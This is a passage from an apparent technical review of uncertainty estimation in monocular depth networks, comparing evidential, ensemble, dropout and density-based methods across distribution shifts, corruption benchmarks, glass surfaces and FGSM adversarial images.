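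Ye and colleagues add the term −|d* − γ| · o to the loss, with its own weight, to keep the gradient from vanishing. This term raises α most where the error is largest. The evidence penalty of Amini and colleagues lowers α in the same places, so the net effect depends on the weights of the two terms.

Researchers still use evidential methods despite these objections. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of user clicks, acknowledges that its training should not, in theory, produce the right distribution. The paper relies on early stopping and a term that rewards spread-out distributions, and treats the result as a useful proxy.

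### Later results on the same rooms and streets

Two later papers used the same rooms and streets but let the competing methods account for noise. Baumann and colleagues compared their own method, a U-Net with two subnetworks, to dropout, an ensemble of five and evidential regression. They replaced the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, trained for 100 passes through the data, and added the average predicted variance to the spread between predictions. *Density-Regression* (Bui and Liu, 2024), which also introduced a new method, made the same addition but kept the Gaussian.

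The table gives the calibration errors on the rooms. The papers define the error differently, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

| Method | Amini and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues | Bui and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.126 | 0.047 (five samples), 0.078 (ten) | 0.263 |
| Ensemble | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.089 |
| Evidential regression | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.190 |
| Gaussian network | not tested | not tested | 0.096 |
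| The paper's own new method | evidential regression | 0.008 | 0.081 |

In both later papers the ensemble was better calibrated than evidential regression, the reverse of the original ranking. The added noise output plausibly explains this, though the training also differed. Each paper's own method came first in its comparison, so the small differences at the top are weak evidence. Baumann and colleagues had to balance the training of their two subnetworks to get their result. Without that step, the calibration error was 0.029, about the same as the ensemble's.

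Baumann and colleagues plotted total and epistemic entropy for the street scenes in ApolloScape. Total entropy rose for every method. Epistemic entropy rose about as much for their network as for the ensemble, but evidential regression separated rooms from streets only modestly. They note that this agrees with *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation* by Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (2022), who trained a similar U-Net on indoor depth maps with simulated Kinect errors. Nair and colleagues found that a Laplace likelihood gave better separation than the alternatives when the training depths contained such errors.

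A modest separation is hard to reconcile with the original AUROC of 0.99 unless the epistemic share of the variance depends on the details of training, as Meinert and colleagues' argument predicts. The depth data determine the total variance, so networks from different laboratories should agree on it, but ν can take almost any value. Baumann and colleagues used another implementation of the evidential loss and a learning rate that started at twice the original and then decreased. They give no AUROC, so the size of the disagreement is unclear.

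**Density-Regression.** The method of Bui and Liu makes the variance depend on how unusual an image's features are. It has three training stages.

1. Train a Gaussian depth network in the usual way.
2. Freeze the encoder and fit a density model to the features of the training images. The model gives a high density p(z) to common features z and a low density to rare ones.
3. Retrain the output layer with a variance that is inversely proportional to p(z).

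An unfamiliar street should produce low-density features and therefore a high variance. This explicitly ties uncertainty to unfamiliarity, which a Gaussian head does not do. It works only if the density model assigns low density to unfamiliar features, and Bui and Liu warn that such models can be hard to fit.

They also compared the predictions on ApolloScape with the true depths, which the original test does not do. In the table below, the stated uncertainty is the square root of the mean variance, and the size ratio is r_rms. The values are in the networks' rescaled units. The Natural Posterior Network is an evidential method that also uses a density model.

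| Method | RMSE, rooms | RMSE, streets | Stated uncertainty, rooms | Stated uncertainty, streets | Size ratio, rooms | Size ratio, streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian network | 0.038 | 0.358 | 0.035 | 0.086 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Dropout | 0.048 | 0.363 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Evidential regression | 0.037 | 0.539 | 0.053 | 0.135 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.038 | 0.401 | 0.040 | 0.136 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
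| Ensemble | 0.030 | 0.344 | 0.042 | 0.132 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Density-Regression | 0.036 | 0.360 | 0.038 | 0.136 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Every method, including the plain Gaussian network, predicted higher uncertainty on the streets than on the rooms. But the predicted uncertainty grew by a factor of only 2 to 3.6, while the error grew by a factor of 7 to 14. The uncertainties were roughly the right size or somewhat too large on the rooms, and between a quarter and two fifths of the right size on the streets. An uncertainty that doubles on unfamiliar images may give a nearly perfect AUROC even when it is far too small.

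The ensemble and Density-Regression did best on the street scenes, with similar results. Density-Regression had the lower calibration error, at 20.7 against 22.6, and the ensemble had the lower RMSE. Evidential regression had the highest RMSE and the highest calibration error, 27.9. Bui and Liu don't report how much the depth results varied across repeated runs, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

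The street calibration errors also suggest that the depth maps were wrong in a consistent direction. Bui and Liu compute the error by summing the squared gaps between the calibration curve and the diagonal at several confidence levels. If they used 100 evenly spaced levels, the largest possible total is about 33. If the uncertainties were far too small but the depths were too near as often as too far, the total would be only about 8. Totals between 20 and 28 would then mean that most of the true depths lay on the same side of the prediction. This would be natural for networks trained only on rooms, which would tend to place a distant street much too close.

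## Choosing shifted images: other places, synthetic scenes, bad weather and ambiguous surfaces

Streets differ from rooms in colour, layout and distance, so almost any uncertainty estimate that depends on the image can separate them. Smaller changes are more common when a system is in use, such as when a car crosses a border, fog comes in, or an engineer replaces the camera. A method that responds to one of these changes may miss another, so the choice of test images can decide which method looks best.

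### Kinds of shift

| Shift | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A different kind of place | Rooms, for a network trained on streets | Whether the uncertainty responds to unfamiliar images at all |
| The same kind of scene elsewhere | Indian roads, for a network trained on German ones | Whether it responds when the layout is familiar but the content is not |
| Rendered images | Computer-generated streets | Sensitivity to the look of an image, with exact depths to check against |
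| Unfamiliar objects | A moose on an ordinary street | Whether the uncertainty rises in the right part of the image |
| Graded corruption | Noise, blur, fog, rain, snow or darkness of increasing strength | Whether the uncertainty grows in step with the error |
| A different camera | Another focal length, a tilted camera, a fisheye lens | Whether it rises when the geometry the network relies on has changed |
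| Two valid depths | A wall behind a glass door | Whether it can express two separate answers |

### One set of detectors on several kinds of shift

The 2023 paper by Hornauer and colleagues on out-of-distribution detection compares several of these shifts. It tests networks trained on the rooms of NYU Depth v2 with 300 unfamiliar images, all outdoor photographs from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. It tests networks trained on KITTI, which was filmed in Germany, with three unfamiliar sets of 300 images each, showing indoor scenes from Places, roads in India, and computer-generated driving scenes from Virtual KITTI. The paper compares each unfamiliar set with the full set of familiar test images, either 654 images of rooms or 652 of German streets. The unfamiliar sets are smaller because such images are rarer in practice.

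The experiments use three depth networks. Monodepth2 is convolutional, while Pixelformer and MonoViT are newer and use transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other. The indoor networks learned from measured depths, and the street networks learned from video alone.

The table gives the AUROC when each image is scored by its mean uncertainty. BayesCap is a second network that learns a distribution around the output of an already trained network. The last column gives results for the method Hornauer and colleagues propose, which tries to reconstruct the photograph.

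| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Network | Flip difference | Likelihood | BayesCap | Dropout | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Depth v2 | Outdoor places | Monodepth2 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| NYU Depth v2 | Outdoor places | Pixelformer | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| KITTI | Rooms | Monodepth2 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| KITTI | Indian roads | Monodepth2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
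| KITTI | Virtual KITTI | Monodepth2 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| KITTI | Rooms | MonoViT | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| KITTI | Indian roads | MonoViT | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| KITTI | Virtual KITTI | MonoViT | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

Many of the scores are below 0.5. The likelihood method's 0.26 on Virtual KITTI means that the synthetic image had the lower uncertainty in about three quarters of the pairs. That score is too far below 0.5 to be due to chance, because the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.02 with 300 and 652 independent images.

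This may be because the likelihood method on KITTI predicts how badly a reconstructed view will match the real one. Rendered surfaces often have less fine texture than photographed ones, so the expected mismatch may be small even where the depth is wrong. Reversing the sign of the score would raise 0.26 to 0.74, but it would also lower the 0.77 for Monodepth2 on outdoor places to 0.23. The better sign therefore depends on the kind of unfamiliar image, and an engineer who doesn't know what kind to expect can't choose it in advance.

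The choice of network affects the scores as much as the choice of images. On images of outdoor places, dropout scored 0.50 with Monodepth2 and 0.88 with Pixelformer. Hornauer and colleagues suggest that Pixelformer's larger size and global attention give it a better representation of the training images. This cannot fully explain the results, because the same change of network lowered the likelihood method's score from 0.77 to 0.41.

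### What a single distant test set can hide

For Monodepth2 trained on KITTI, the flip difference separated rooms from streets with an AUROC of 0.97 and an FPR95 of 12%. On Indian roads, the AUROC was 0.60 and the FPR95 was 94%, about what guessing would give. Testing only on rooms would have made flipping, which takes little compute, look like a nearly perfect detector. With MonoViT, the flip difference had an AUROC of 0.94 on rooms but did slightly worse than chance on Indian roads, where dropout did better.

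Even for very unfamiliar scenes, AUROC depends on the direction of the shift. Amini and colleagues trained on rooms, tested on streets and got AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 for every method. In *Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression*, Yu, Franchi and colleagues (2023) trained on streets (KITTI), tested on rooms (NYU Depth v2) and computed AUROC over pixels instead of images. An ensemble scored 0.62, an evidential network 0.71, and dropout applied only after training 0.18.

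The short distances in rooms could explain much of this, as they could for Kendall and Gal's outdoor networks. The experiments also use different networks and training, and neither paper reports how well predicted depth alone would separate the two sets.

Smaller shifts are a better test of the size of the uncertainty. In *UfM\**, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze trained networks on NYU Depth v2 and tested them on 100 indoor sequences from ScanNet. About 70% of the predicted depths were within 25% of the truth for every uncertainty method, so the negative log-likelihoods are comparable. They were 1.3 for an ensemble of ten, 3.5 for an evidential network, 3.9 for dropout and 4.1 for a single Gaussian network. The calibration errors hardly distinguished the four methods, ranging only from 0.16 to 0.19. Sudhakar and colleagues add that calibration scores stop being informative when a shift is so large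 that accuracy is poor everywhere.

### How the reconstruction detector works

The best detector in the table adds a second decoder to a finished depth network.

1. Freeze the depth network, including the encoder that turns an image into features.
2. Build an image decoder with nearly the same design as the depth decoder, but with new weights and three output channels for colour instead of one for depth.
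3. Train it to reproduce the familiar training images from the frozen features. The loss is the mean absolute difference between the original and the reconstruction.
4. For a new image, take the largest of the three colour differences at each pixel and average over the image.
5. Reject the image if this average is above a threshold.

The depth predictions do not change. The encoder learned to keep the information that helps predict depth, and the image decoder learned to fill in the rest from the training images, so it fills in the wrong things on an unfamiliar image.

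Hornauer and colleagues checked whether the frozen depth features matter by training an encoder and image decoder together from scratch on KITTI. This version reconstructed every image well, familiar or not. Its AUROC, averaged over the three unfamiliar sets, was 0.52 with the Monodepth2 design and 0.35 with MonoViT's, compared with 0.96 and 0.98 for the frozen encoders. Training the depth network and the image decoder at the same time also gave good detection but made the depths less accurate, raising Monodepth2's AbsRel from 0.090 to 0.101.

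### Unfamiliar colours or wrong depths?

The detector may be responding to colour rather than to bad depth. Hornauer and colleagues observe that the image decoder reproduces the outlines of unfamiliar images but gets their colours wrong, and they attribute the high reconstruction error to this colour shift. The depth decoder plays no part in the score, so replacing it with one that output random numbers would leave every AUROC in the last column unchanged.

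The depth errors on Virtual KITTI partly answer the objection.

| Network | Test images | AbsRel | RMSE (metres) | Within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | KITTI | 0.090 | 3.9 | 91% |
| Monodepth2 | Virtual KITTI | 0.305 | 15.8 | 51% |
| MonoViT | KITTI | 0.079 | 3.5 | 93% |
| MonoViT | Virtual KITTI | 0.257 | 14.7 | 56% |

The relative error more than tripled for both networks, so a system that rejected the synthetic images would mostly have been right. Some of the increase may come from harder pixels, because a renderer can supply depths for distant and high surfaces that a lidar misses.

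However, the table compares only two averages. It doesn't show that the synthetic images with the highest reconstruction errors also had the worst depth estimates. The paper gives no depth errors for the Indian roads or for Places, so it is unknown how well the detector finds bad depth estimates on those two sets.

Detecting unfamiliar images and detecting errors are different tasks, and no detector can score perfectly on both if some unfamiliar images have good depth maps. Suppose a test has 50 familiar images, all with good depth maps, and 50 unfamiliar ones, half of them with bad depth maps. A detector that gives every unfamiliar image the same high score and every familiar image the same low score has an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliarity. Its AUROC for bad depth is 0.83, because it gives the 25 unfamiliar images with good depth maps the same score as the 25 with bad ones. A detector that gives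 the high score only to the 25 images with bad depth maps has an AUROC of 1 for bad depth but 0.75 for unfamiliarity. This second detector would score lower on a standard out-of-distribution test, although it is more useful for deciding whether to trust a depth map.

Two experiments would test the colour objection more directly. The first changes the tint of familiar images. If the depth maps stay accurate but the reconstruction error rises, the detector is raising false alarms. The second keeps the colours and changes the geometry, for example by tilting the camera. Van Dijk and de Croon showed that MonoDepth's depth map reflects only part of a change in pitch, so the depths would be wrong while the colours stayed familiar. A classifier that sees only each image's colour histogram would also be a useful baseline. If it separates the two sets as well as the detector does, the test set is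 too easy to show anything about depth.

### Graded corruption

Corruption tests take ordinary test images and damage them by known amounts. The scene and its measured depths stay the same, so any increase in error comes from the damage. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *RoboDepth*, built the most widely used set for depth. It has 18 corruptions in three groups:

- weather and lighting: brightness, darkness, fog, frost, snow and altered contrast
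- sensor and movement: four kinds of blur, elastic distortion and reduced colour depth
- data processing: four kinds of noise, pixelation and JPEG compression

KITTI-C applies all of them to KITTI's test images at five strengths, which gives 62,730 images. NYUDepth2-C leaves out fog, frost and snow, which rarely occur indoors, and has 39,240 images at four strengths. Kong and colleagues tested 32 outdoor and 10 indoor networks trained on the clean images. Their error score combines two standard measures:

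DEE = (AbsRel + 1 − δ₁) / 2

Monodepth2 trained on video had an average DEE of 0.256 on KITTI-C, compared with about 0.12 on clean images. Its average was highest for noise and other processing faults (0.307) and lowest for blur and other sensor faults (0.204). MonoViT averaged 0.187 with high-resolution input. Monodepth2 trained on both video and stereo pairs was as accurate as the video version on clean images but averaged 0.334 on KITTI-C, so accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to robustness.

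The benchmark also reports a resilience rate, which divides the accuracy on damaged images (1 − DEE) by the accuracy on clean ones. An inaccurate network can score well on this measure because it has less accuracy to lose. SimIPU without pre-training kept 92.5% of its accuracy on NYUDepth2-C, while AdaBins kept only 85.8%. But AdaBins was still more accurate on the damaged images, with a DEE of 0.238 compared with SimIPU's 0.419.

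Simulated corruptions are only useful if they resemble real ones. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned Monodepth2 on their corruptions, and the network then did better on other driving datasets, especially one with fog, though that fog was also simulated. Fine-tuning on a single corruption usually helped with that corruption, but fine-tuning on severe weather or movement effects could make the network worse on other corruptions. The rules of *The RoboDepth Challenge* (2023), a competition based on the benchmark, banned entrants from using any of the 18 corruptions in training, which kept the corrupted test images unfamiliar.

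RoboDepth scores only depth predictions. To test uncertainty with it, a researcher would plot the mean predicted uncertainty against the mean error at each corruption strength and check whether they rise together.

### Weather, new objects and the ranking of pixels

*MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) scored uncertainty in bad weather. Its dataset contains 10,413 rendered driving images, including 3,420 for training and 6,501 for testing. The training images show clear weather, by day and night. The test images fall into seven subsets: normal scenes, normal scenes with the sun directly overhead, scenes with unfamiliar objects, medium bad weather (fog, rain or snow), heavy bad weather, and each of these two strengths of bad weather combined with unfamiliar objects. The unfamiliar objects belong to nine classes absent from the training set, including bears, moose, bicycles and rubbish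 bags.

The table compares normal scenes with heavy weather for NeWCRFs, a transformer-based depth network. SLURP is a second network that predicts the errors of NeWCRFs. The AUSE is in metres, so it grows when the errors grow. The last two columns correct for this by dividing the AUSE by the RMSE.

| Method | RMSE, normal | RMSE, heavy weather | AUSE, normal | AUSE, heavy weather | AUSE / RMSE, normal | AUSE / RMSE, heavy weather |
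|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian head | 3.23 | 7.68 | 0.31 | 1.74 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Ensemble of three | 3.20 | 7.50 | 0.29 | 1.18 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Dropout | 3.21 | 6.28 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| SLURP | 3.36 | 6.99 | 0.47 | 1.71 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The Gaussian head and the ensemble ranked pixels about equally well in clear weather. Both ranked them less well in heavy weather, but the ensemble was clearly better. Dropout's ranking was the worst in clear weather and hardly changed in heavy weather, where dropout gave the most accurate depths.

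Unfamiliar objects reduced accuracy much less than heavy weather did. The unmodified network's depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 92% of pixels in normal scenes, 90% in scenes with unfamiliar objects and 63% in heavy weather. An unfamiliar object, such as a moose, covers few pixels, so a test with unfamiliar objects should score the pixels on those objects separately.

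The subset with the sun overhead had lower relative errors than the normal scenes, and the unmodified network's estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 95% of pixels. A change in lighting can leave depth estimates as accurate as before, so higher uncertainty on those images would be a false alarm.

Fog in MUAD causes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Franchi and colleagues designed the dataset on the assumption that bad weather causes the aleatoric kind and new objects cause the epistemic kind. Fog hides information that no amount of training could restore, which makes some of the uncertainty aleatoric. But the training images contain no fog, so the network has also never learned how fog changes the look of a street. Adding foggy images to the training set would remove some of the extra error, so that part is epistemic by definition.

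### The discretised Dirichlet method under noise

Yu and colleagues wanted uncertainty estimates that stay reliable on damaged images, without changing the depth network. Their auxiliary network has two parts. One is trained with a likelihood loss to predict the size of the depth network's errors, and its output serves as the aleatoric estimate. The other, called DIDO, provides the epistemic estimate.

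Most pixels have small errors and a few have very large ones. Yu and colleagues argue that this imbalance leads an ordinary evidential network to assign high evidence almost everywhere. DIDO therefore discards the size of the errors and keeps only their order. For each training image, it sorts the pixels by error and divides them into K groups of equal size. The network then learns to predict each pixel's group. It outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each group, and the uncertainty is

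u = K / S, with S = Σ (eₖ + 1)

With eight groups and no evidence, S is 8 and the uncertainty is 1. If the evidence adds up to 72, S is 80 and the uncertainty is 0.1. This uncertainty has no unit of length, so it can be used to rank pixels but not to set a safety distance.

The training loss also has a term that pulls the evidence towards zero, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Jürgens and colleagues object that, with such penalties, λ rather than the data sets the total amount of epistemic uncertainty, and this objection appears to apply here too.

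Yu and colleagues tested the aleatoric part by applying 18 corruptions to KITTI images at five strengths and comparing several assumptions about the distribution of the errors. AUSE and AURG add up to the gain from a perfect ranking, so the share of that gain achieved by each version can be calculated from the published scores. The table uses RMSE as the error measure.

| Assumed distribution | AUSE, clean | AUSE, strongest damage | Share of possible gain, clean | Share of possible gain, strongest damage |
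|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.20 | 1.76 | 90% | 72% |
| Gaussian | 0.20 | 2.04 | 90% | 67% |
| Normal Inverse-Gamma | 0.21 | 2.41 | 90% | 61% |
| Generalised Gaussian | 0.26 | 3.88 | 88% | 38% |

The four versions were nearly equal on clean images, but under the strongest damage one achieved barely half as much of the possible gain as the best. The Laplace result is for an auxiliary network whose two parts have separate encoders. With a shared encoder, its share of the possible gain under the strongest damage fell to 66%.

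DIDO had an AUROC of 0.98 on the shift from streets to rooms, compared with 0.62 for the ensemble. Yu and colleagues also used the sky in ordinary KITTI images as unfamiliar input. Lidar gets no return from the sky, so sky pixels never contribute to training. They tested whether these pixels had higher uncertainty than pixels with measured depth. DIDO's AUROC was 1.00 on clean images and 0.99 under the strongest damage. An ensemble scored 0.94 and 0.92, and an evidential network fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

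The sky test needs no extra images and checks a real gap in the training data. But the sky is nearly always at the top of the image, so an uncertainty estimate that only increased with height in the image would also score well. A fair comparison should include that rule as a baseline.

### Newer tests on foundation models

Comparing streets with rooms tells us little about depth foundation models, but these models still fail on some quite ordinary images. *UfM\** reports that Depth Anything V2 averages 76% accuracy on ScanNet but can drop to zero on individual images. *Adapting Depth Anything to Adverse Imaging Conditions with Events* (2026) finds that extreme lighting and motion blur still degrade foundation models, and that training on artificially damaged images gives only limited improvement.

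In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) isolated the causes more carefully by changing one property of a scene at a time. They generated 38 three-dimensional scenes by computer, each with one main object such as a chair or a fish, and tested nine depth models on 13,693 variations of these scenes. None of the models had trained on images from this generator.

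Changes of camera were among the hardest. The researchers measured instability as how much the relative error on the main object varied within each kind of change. Averaged over the models, it was 0.55 when the focal length changed and the camera moved to keep the object the same size, 0.42 when the camera rolled, and 0.18 when the lighting changed. In one rolled image, Depth Pro placed the middle of a fish closer to the camera than its head, which was the nearest part. Thin bars in front of a chair led Depth Anything V2 to predict a nearly vertical seat. When the researchers added a bump to a desk, UniDepthV2 predicted a flat surface, as desks usually have.

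Depth Pro had the lowest average error, but UniDepthV2 varied less, particularly when the camera rolled. Nugent and colleagues rescaled each prediction to fit the object's true depths before scoring it, so these results leave out errors in overall distance, which a change of focal length could well cause too.

The study's design would suit evaluating uncertainty better than most existing tests, though the study doesn't do this. Each image is paired with one that differs in one known way. A good uncertainty map should change little when only the lighting changes, because the errors hardly change, and its values should rise when the camera rolls, because the errors grow. A detector of unfamiliar images might instead respond strongly to the lighting and only weakly to the roll.

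Images can also be unfamiliar because of the lens. *MetricAnything* (2026) shows depth maps for fisheye and panoramic photographs, neither of which its model was trained on, but only as visual examples.

For bad weather, researchers increasingly add real photographs to the simulated ones. *OpenDepth* (2026) tests on two sets of night driving scenes and on 500 images each of fog, rain and cloud, alongside KITTI-C. Real weather avoids the question of whether a simulation is realistic, but it can corrupt the measured depths as well as the photographs. In *MetricAnything*'s road tests, rain and fog made the lidar record false points or miss important objects entirely. Scoring an uncertainty map against such measurements may penalize it where it is correct. Simulated fog added to a clear image leaves the original depths unchanged, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

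### Surfaces with two valid depths

A pixel that shows a wall through a glass door has two correct depths. The sensor determines which one is recorded as the true depth. Ultrasound measures the distance to the glass, while lidar often passes through it. *One Scene, Two Depths* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies whether depth models predict the distance to the glass or to the background. Its benchmark, MD-3k, has 3,161 photographs of scenes with glass. In each, annotators marked two points and recorded which is nearer, once for the glass surface and once for the background behind it.

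The two answers conflict in 1,378 of the photographs, so a single depth map can match only one answer. The table shows how often each model matched each surface in these photographs.

| Model | Agrees with the glass | Agrees with the background |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything, large | 5% | 95% |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 65% | 35% |
| Depth Anything V2, large, tuned for indoor scenes | 70% | 30% |
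| Depth Anything V2, large, tuned for outdoor scenes | 36% | 64% |
| Depth Pro | 68% | 32% |
| Marigold | 40% | 60% |

Two generations of the same model family gave opposite results, and fine-tuning on different scenes also changed which surface a model reported. Xu and colleagues conclude that the choice of surface is a convention learned from the training data.

Xu and colleagues also found that some models can produce the other answer. They passed each photograph through a Laplacian filter, which keeps edges and fine detail and removes smooth areas, and ran the unchanged model on the result. The large Depth Anything V2 then agreed with the background 84% of the time, up from 35%. In 52% of the conflicting cases, the normal and filtered runs together gave both correct orders. The filter had little effect on the original Depth Anything and failed on textured glass. It also doesn't reveal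 which of the two maps shows the glass, so they used the benchmark's labels to decide that once for each model. All the photographs come from one collection, and the labels give only the order of two points, not distances.

A single variance describes this situation badly, as it does at the edge of a chair. Suppose a glass door is 1.5 metres away, the wall behind it is 5 metres away, and 30% of similar training pixels recorded the glass while 70% recorded the wall. The best Gaussian has a mean of 3.95 metres, in the empty space between the door and the wall, and a standard deviation of 1.6 metres. Its density is about three times higher at the mean than at the glass. Its 68% interval runs from 2.35 to 5.55 metres, so it leaves out the glass, which is the surface a robot would hit.

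If the network has instead learned to predict the distance to the wall, it may predict 5 metres with a small uncertainty, which is reasonable for the wall. Copies of the network trained on the same data would probably agree, so an ensemble wouldn't reveal the glass either. Models that learned different conventions might disagree there, as the two generations of Depth Anything do.

The glass and the wall are both visible, so neither depth is noise. A mixture of distributions could represent both, and a test should then check whether one peak lies near the glass and another near the wall. An ordinary error score would penalise one of the two depths.

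### A recommended set of shifts

Researchers should report a separate result for each shift, because an average would hide the differences the tests are meant to find. They should give the depth error next to each detection score and repeat the comparison on at least two networks. They should also report how well simple rules, such as ones based on the mean predicted depth or the colour histogram, distinguish the same shifted images from familiar ones. The following set covers the main risks with moderate effort.

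1. **The same kind of scene from another dataset**, such as ScanNet for a network trained on NYU Depth v2. Depth is still partly accurate and measurements exist, so this is the best place to check the size of the uncertainty.
2. **The same kind of scene in another country**, such as Indian roads for a network trained on KITTI. This was the hardest of the three KITTI tests for the flip difference and the reconstruction detector.
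3. **Rendered scenes**, such as Virtual KITTI. Exact depths show whether the images with high uncertainty are also the ones with large errors.
4. **Graded corruption**, such as KITTI-C, with the corruptions kept out of training. The same scene at several strengths shows whether uncertainty and error rise together.
5. **A change that leaves depth accurate**, such as new lighting in a generated scene. It exposes detectors that react to appearance alone.
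6. **A change of camera**, at least in focal length and roll. Foundation models find these changes hard, and the picture can otherwise look entirely normal.
7. **Real night, rain and fog**, with the measured depths checked for lidar faults. Simulated weather may leave out effects that matter on the road.
8. **Glass**, with both surfaces labelled. No other test here shows whether the output can express two answers.
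9. **One very different kind of place**, in both directions if possible. A method that fails here has a basic fault, but passing is weak evidence that it will work on anything closer to home.

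## Adversarial images

To make an adversarial image, an attacker uses the network itself to find the alteration that most harms its predictions. The shifts discussed so far, such as fog or a new country, are not chosen this way. Most depth experiments create adversarial images with the same simple method. Attacks increase the depth error in these experiments, but the results differ on how much the predicted uncertainty increases with it.

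### The fast gradient sign method

During training, software computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, instead computes how the loss changes with each pixel value and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the image, L is a loss such as the squared depth error, and ε is the size of the change. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so every value moves by the full ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.02, a value of 0.50 becomes 0.52 if its gradient is +0.3, and 0.48 if its gradient is −0.001. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, and this change is about five of them.

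The attack works because many tiny changes add up. For small ε, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Each image in the standard indoor test has 160 by 128 pixels and three colour channels, or 61,440 values. Moving each value by ε in a random direction has much less effect, because the changes mostly cancel. If all the gradients were the same size, the loss would typically change by only 1/248 as much (248 is the square root of 61,440). Random noise of the same strength is therefore a natural control for the attack.

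Computing the gradient requires access to the network's weights. Researchers call this a white-box attack.

### The first depth experiment

Amini and colleagues ran the dropout, ensemble and evidential networks from their street test on their indoor test images, perturbed by FGSM with ε up to 0.04. As ε grew, RMSE and average predicted uncertainty rose for all three methods. For the evidential network, the entropies of the test images shifted steadily upwards. In their example image, the uncertain areas stayed close to the areas with large errors.

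According to the paper, the experiment is meant to show that uncertainty increases on attacked images, not to propose a defence against state-of-the-art attacks. The results are curves of averages, with no AUROC for distinguishing attacked from clean images, so they don't show how many attacked images an uncertainty threshold would catch.

In *Normalizing flow based uncertainty estimation for deep regression analysis*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test on their own method, FlowNet, which adds a density model to an evidential network. Error and uncertainty again rose together, although ensembles gave better uncertainty estimates at high noise levels. Zhang and colleagues also say they are not offering a defence. Their calibration errors for the three older methods on clean images of rooms match the 2020 values to three decimals. They may have reused the published figures,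 so the match is weak evidence that the original result replicates.

### Training depths with outliers

For their training data, Nair and colleagues used the same filled-in depth maps as Amini and colleagues but added outliers by simulating the sensor's noise. They trained Gaussian, Laplace and evidential networks three times each and tested them against depths without outliers.

The researchers expected the Laplace distribution to work best with false depth readings, because its loss grows with the absolute error instead of the squared error. A measured depth ten scale units from the prediction adds 50 to the Gaussian loss but only 10 to the Laplace loss, so a few false readings distort training less with the Laplace loss.

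Under FGSM, the depth error rose for all three networks. Entropy rose for the Laplace and Gaussian networks, and less for the evidential one. The Gaussian network's entropy also varied widely at low ε, so it was sometimes high on unattacked images.

In 2020, by contrast, evidential uncertainty had risen clearly under the same attack. The outliers could explain the difference. They can appear at almost any pixel, so the network makes large errors throughout training, and the evidence penalty then lowers the evidence everywhere. Uncertainty would therefore be higher even without an attack, and attacked images would stand out less. A one-dimensional experiment in the same paper, where evidential uncertainty broke down once 10% of the labels were outliers, fits this explanation.

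But outliers cannot be the whole explanation, because Baumann and colleagues added none and their evidential network also showed no marked change in uncertainty under attack. The table gives their mean absolute errors for that network and for their own U-Net with two subnetworks.

| ε | Error, two-subnetwork U-Net | Error, evidential network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
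| 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The two-subnetwork U-Net's epistemic entropy rose with its error, and an ensemble's entropy also shifted substantially. The evidential network's error more than quadrupled without a comparable shift in entropy. The table's first error figure for the U-Net is lower than the 0.020 in the paper's main results, so the U-Net's error may have grown less steeply than it does in the table.

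The weight of the evidence penalty, λ, is another possible cause. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* compares evidential image classifiers under FGSM at several penalty strengths, and also finds that adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, is sensitive to the penalty and can become ineffective. Meinert and colleagues found that the depth data do not determine the epistemic share of the variance, which also suggests that λ could be a cause.

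### When error grows faster than uncertainty

Bui and Liu's results are the most useful because they include both error and stated uncertainty for six methods on the same attacked images of rooms. The growth factors and size ratios below come from those results. The size ratio is again r_rms, whose ideal value is 1.

| Method | Growth in error | Growth in uncertainty | Size ratio, clean | Size ratio, attacked | Negative log-likelihood, attacked |
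|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian network | 1.6× | 1.03× | 1.1 | 1.7 | −1.99 |
| Dropout | 1.9× | 1.2× | 0.9 | 1.4 | −1.13 |
| Evidential regression | 3.6× | 2.4× | 0.7 | 1.1 | 13.31 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 2.7× | 1.3× | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.12 |
| Ensemble | 2.0× | 1.02× | 0.7 | 1.4 | −2.39 |
| Density-Regression | 1.7× | 1.2× | 1.0 | 1.4 | −2.23 |

Every method's error grew faster than its uncertainty. For the Gaussian network and the ensemble, uncertainty rose by only 2 to 3% while error grew by 64% and 95%.

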